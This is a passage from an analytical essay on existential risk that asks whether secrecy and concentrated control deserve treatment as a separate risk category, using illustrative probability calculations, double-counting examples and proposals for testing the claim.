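An earthquake is a hazard. A city is exposed to that hazard if it is in an earthquake zone, and vulnerable to it if its houses are badly built. "Boring apocalypses" are slow collapses in which a society with many weak points succumbs to shocks that a sturdier one would survive. According to *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report for the United Nations' disaster-risk office also defined its most worrying hazards by how they combine with vulnerability and exposure.

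Because the three quantities multiply, halving a vulnerability halves the risk from every hazard that depends on it. But nobody has a scale for measuring them, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a way to calculate risk.

Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are inherent to being human, such as the need for food and air. People create others by failing to act, by acting carelessly, or on purpose. Two of the deliberate ones involve secrecy or concentrated control. An intelligence service may discover a flaw in the software that runs essential services and keep it secret, hoping to use it against a rival, which leaves its own country open to the same attack. The United States gives one person the authority to launch nuclear weapons while relying on warning systems that can fail, because it wants to be able to retaliate quickly.

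On this view, secrecy is usually a vulnerability. At Sverdlovsk the hazard was anthrax, and secrecy made its victims more vulnerable because their doctors did not know what they were treating. But secrecy can also affect whether people create a hazard at all. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards would be so large that vulnerability would hardly matter. A nuclear test that ignited the atmosphere would have been one. Preparation could not have helped, so the only useful safeguard was a better decision about whether to hold the test.

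### The people who create the danger

Other research starts with the people who might cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagines two worlds. In one, almost everybody has access to weapons that could destroy the world. In the other, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can use it. The more limited access in the second world would not make it safer if its people were psychopaths and the people of the first were pacifists.

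But good intentions do not prevent accidents. Torres supposes that 500 people out of ten billion each have a button that would destroy civilisation, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

This example supports concentrated control. If only ten people had buttons, the chance would fall to about 10%. To cancel that benefit, secrecy would have to make those ten so careless that each had about a 40% chance of pressing the button by mistake, which would bring the total back to 99%.

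But a group's resources matter as well as its size. In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled a biological attack as a series of steps, including having the idea, making and testing the weapon, avoiding capture and spreading the disease worldwide. An attacker must succeed at every step. If a lone attacker has a 10% chance at each of four steps and a government has an 80% chance, the lone attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the government about 41% of the time. One government is then as dangerous as about 4,000 lone attackers who try equally often. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that powerful groups pose more of the current risk, although there are fewer of them.

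Few governments want to kill everybody. Gary Ackerman and Zachary Kallenborn searched the literature in 2023 for groups with both the wish and the ability to destroy humanity, and found none. The greater worry is therefore powerful people who accept a risk to humanity while pursuing something else. Luke Kemp makes a similar point about unchecked institutions. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that some of history's worst crimes depended on the character of individual dictators, and proposed finding ways to keep malevolent people out of power. Such screening matters more when few people are in charge, because a society with many independent decision-makers can survive a few bad ones.

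### Three tests

A condition should be listed as a separate existential risk if it meets three requirements. It must have its own route to extinction or to a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It must be something that would still be dangerous if every other listed risk disappeared. And it must need different remedies from the other risks.

| | Its own route? | Still dangerous without the other listed risks? | Different remedies? |
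|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No | No | Partly, such as inspections and protection for whistleblowers |
| Concentrated control | Yes, if a few people seize power for good | Only if the list leaves out lock-in | Yes, such as limits on how much force one person commands |
| Both together | The same route | Only if the list leaves out lock-in | Yes, both sets |

Without dangerous germs, weapons or AI systems, a secret laboratory could waste money or mistreat its patients, but it could hardly end civilisation. The case for treating secrecy as a distinct risk is stronger when considering remedies, because a rule that companies must report accidents promptly can apply to any kind of accident. However, making a laboratory safer or testing an AI system better also reduces the harm that secrecy can do.

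Concentrated control has a stronger claim than secrecy to being a distinct existential risk. According to *What is existential security?*, Ord's definition covers extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. A few people who took over the world and could never be removed might bring about such a dystopia without killing anyone. But if a list of existential risks already includes lock-in, concentrated control is a cause of that risk, and this danger would not exist without lock-in.

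Secrecy and concentrated control together do not create an additional route to existential catastrophe. Secrecy might let a small group finish its takeover before anyone resisted, but the group would still need power over soldiers, machines or wealth. Several of the takeovers that Davidson and colleagues describe, such as a president commanding a loyal robot army, could happen in public. Lock-in should therefore count as a distinct risk, with concentrated control as one of its main causes. Secrecy makes lock-in and several other risks worse.

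### Counting the same danger twice

Suppose the total existential risk over some period is 10% if research is open and 14% if it is secret, and each possible catastrophe appears in the list once, under its immediate cause. The invented figures might look like this:

| Immediate cause | Open research | Secret research |
|---|---|---|
| AI accidents | 5% | 8% |
| Lock-in | 1% | 2% |
| Everything else | 4% | 4% |
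| Total | 10% | 14% |

If research is secret today, secrecy contributes 4 percentage points under Ord's formula, 3 through AI accidents and 1 through lock-in. Adding a separate line for "secrecy, 4%" to the right-hand column would count those points twice and bring the total to 18%.

The 4-point figure is still useful for setting priorities. Preventing lock-in altogether would lower the risk by only 2 points, so a government that could open up research at the same cost should do that first.

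The contributions of different risk factors can't be added together either. Suppose the extra 3 points of risk from AI accidents arise only when a company both hides a fault and hurries to beat a rival. Ending either the secrecy or the race would prevent these accidents, so each factor contributes 3 points. But removing both would lower the risk by only 3 points, not 6.

Secrecy and concentrated control can interact in a similar way. Suppose the lock-in figures of 1% with open research and 2% with secret research apply when a few companies control AI, and that they would be 0.1% and 0.2% if control were widely shared. Secrecy then adds 1 percentage point when control is concentrated but only 0.1 points when it is shared. Concentration adds 0.9 points when research is open and 1.8 points when it is secret. With these figures, concentration raises the risk more than secrecy does, though different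 assumptions could reverse that.

Researchers can avoid double counting by splitting a risk factor into the separate routes by which it raises existential risk. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) does this for war. Tension between great powers might make other risks worse, a war might destroy civilisation directly, or it might leave survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster. A researcher could count each route once and still add up the total risk involving war.

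### Why it may deserve separate treatment

A risk factor can justify its own experts and laws without being counted as a separate existential risk. Governments have policies on tobacco, for example, although death certificates list the diseases it causes. 80,000 Hours lists war between great powers as a separate entry among the world's problems, and its *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%.

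Specialists may neglect secrecy because they study each hazard separately. Historians of medicine wrote about the plutonium injections, arms-control experts investigated Sverdlovsk, and AI researchers examined the attack on Hugging Face. A specialist looking at only one case might blame the doctors, the Soviet system or a badly designed test. Together, the cases raise the more general question of who decides when victims and other outsiders learn of a danger.

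Studying hazards one at a time can also encourage people to stop at partial solutions. Liu and colleagues warn that politicians may favor a simple technical fix to avoid harder changes. Better vaccines, for example, would help, but they would not make a government admit that a virus had escaped from its laboratory.

The best argument for treating secrecy and concentrated control as a separate risk is that some remedies would still work for technologies that nobody has invented yet. For example, a law protecting employees who report hidden dangers need not name a particular technology. Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year would make a catastrophe about 99% likely within 5,000 years, so a lasting state of low risk, which Ord calls "existential security", requires institutions that can deal with one new danger after another.

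Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, adds that governing science includes scientists' training, their sense of responsibility and their colleagues' expectations, as well as laws. People have invoked the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a model for nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI. This suggests that habits of self-examination can spread between fields, though the conference's example is much harder to follow when money or a war is at stake.

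### Why the category may be too broad

"Reduce secrecy" is poor advice unless the adviser specifies which secrets. Secrets include a submarine's position, a patient's medical records, the method for making a deadly virus and news that the virus has escaped. Publishing news of the escape could save lives, but publishing the method could lead to deaths.

Ord recognises that some conditions increase the risk at one level and reduce it at another. Suppose the 10% risk under open research assumes that governments still hide methods for causing mass deaths. If they published those as well, the risk might rise to 12%. The risk would then be 12% with no secrecy, 10% with a little and 14% with as much as there is today. Ord's formula compares today's level of secrecy with none, so it would put secrecy's contribution at 14% − 12% = 2 percentage points, although a better choice of secrets could reduce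 the risk by 4. A single number for secrecy also wouldn't show that a little reduces the risk while a lot increases it.

Concentrated control has the same problem, because Kemp regards it as a source of danger while the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Nick Bostrom treat it as a possible remedy. Sundaram recounts that Russell feared the destructive possibilities of science and wanted a single world government to control all military force, which he saw as the basis for economic equality and individual freedom. Bostrom has since proposed something similar in case a very destructive invention becomes easy to make.

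Whether secrecy and concentrated control raise or lower risk may also depend on the technology. Torres's buttons show why only a few people should hold a weapon that anyone might set off by mistake. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord similarly argues that the small number of past attacks is weak evidence about the future if a million times as many people gain the ability to carry them out. By contrast, the more people understand a safety test for an AI system, the more of its faults they can find.

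Other broad risk factors have this problem too. poppinfresh suspects that international tension makes cooperation harder and speeds up weapons research, but that it might also encourage countries to develop defences and adopt different policies, so they do not all make the same mistake. The direction of the overall effect was so unclear that poppinfresh left this route out of the model. Leaving out an estimate is more honest than guessing, but it can lead readers to treat an unknown risk as zero.

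A category this flexible makes it easy for people to confirm what they already believe. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a programme for challenging influential ideas, makes this criticism of Ord's various ways of ranking risks. Someone who worries most about AI can stress how likely a catastrophe is, while someone who worries about nuclear war can stress how soon it might happen and how many other risks it would worsen. Similarly, someone who distrusts technology companies could blame secrecy for the accidents those companies hide and ignore the weapon designs that governments have kept from terrorists.

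These objections do not rule out a narrower category, such as "concealment of accidents and safety evidence from people who could act on them." This category would exclude submarines and recipes for viruses, and it would be much easier to study.

### Can anyone prove the claim wrong?

If people treat a clean inspection as a sign of good concealment, no evidence can disprove the claim that a company is hiding faults. The theory of a breakaway civilisation has the same problem.

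A simple calculation shows where that reasoning fails. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious fault, and that inspectors would find such a fault 60% of the time. Without a fault, they always find nothing. If they find nothing, the probability of a hidden fault should fall to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

A second independent inspection that also finds nothing should lower the probability of a fault to 14%. A clean result could raise the probability only if inspectors found nothing more often at companies with faults than at companies without them, which is hard to imagine. If the company chose what the inspectors saw, their chance of finding a fault might be close to zero, and the estimate would hardly change, but it still should not go up.

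The size of the existential risk is much harder to check. *A critique of The Precipice* points out that forecasters get almost no feedback on events that have never happened and may be decades away. Natural disasters at least have a long record. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and Ord infers that the natural risk of extinction is probably less than one in 2,000 per century. If it had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Secret weapons laboratories have existed for little more than a century and AI companies for much less, and nobody knows how many secret projects there have been.

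The earlier steps of the argument are easier to test. If secrecy makes serious mistakes more common, secret laboratories should have more accidents than open ones doing equally dangerous work. Researchers could compare military and civilian laboratories that handled the same germs, once governments open the military records. They would need to choose the laboratories before reading about their accidents, to avoid favoring those with famous disasters. If the secret laboratories had similar or lower accident rates, that would count heavily against the claim.

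Critics of secrecy could also test their view against the findings of the evaluators now working inside AI companies. Before each assessment, they could write down how far ahead of released models they expect the unreleased ones to be and how many serious undisclosed faults they expect the evaluators to find. If evaluators with free access found almost no such faults over several years, the critics should change their minds about AI companies, whatever they believed about weapons laboratories.

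New disclosure laws should also have visible effects. The number of reported accidents will probably rise at first, because companies will report ones they used to keep quiet about, so that number is a poor measure of safety. Researchers should instead count harm that outsiders can see, such as break-ins at other organisations. If this harm fell no faster where disclosure was compulsory, or if companies used their rivals' reports to speed up dangerous work, the case for disclosure would be weaker.

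To study how much secrecy contributes to lock-in, historians could compare rulers who seized power through a hidden plot with those who dismantled democracy in public. If those who acted in public succeeded as often and stayed in power as long, secrecy would seem to add little to the danger, and concentrated control would deserve more of the attention.
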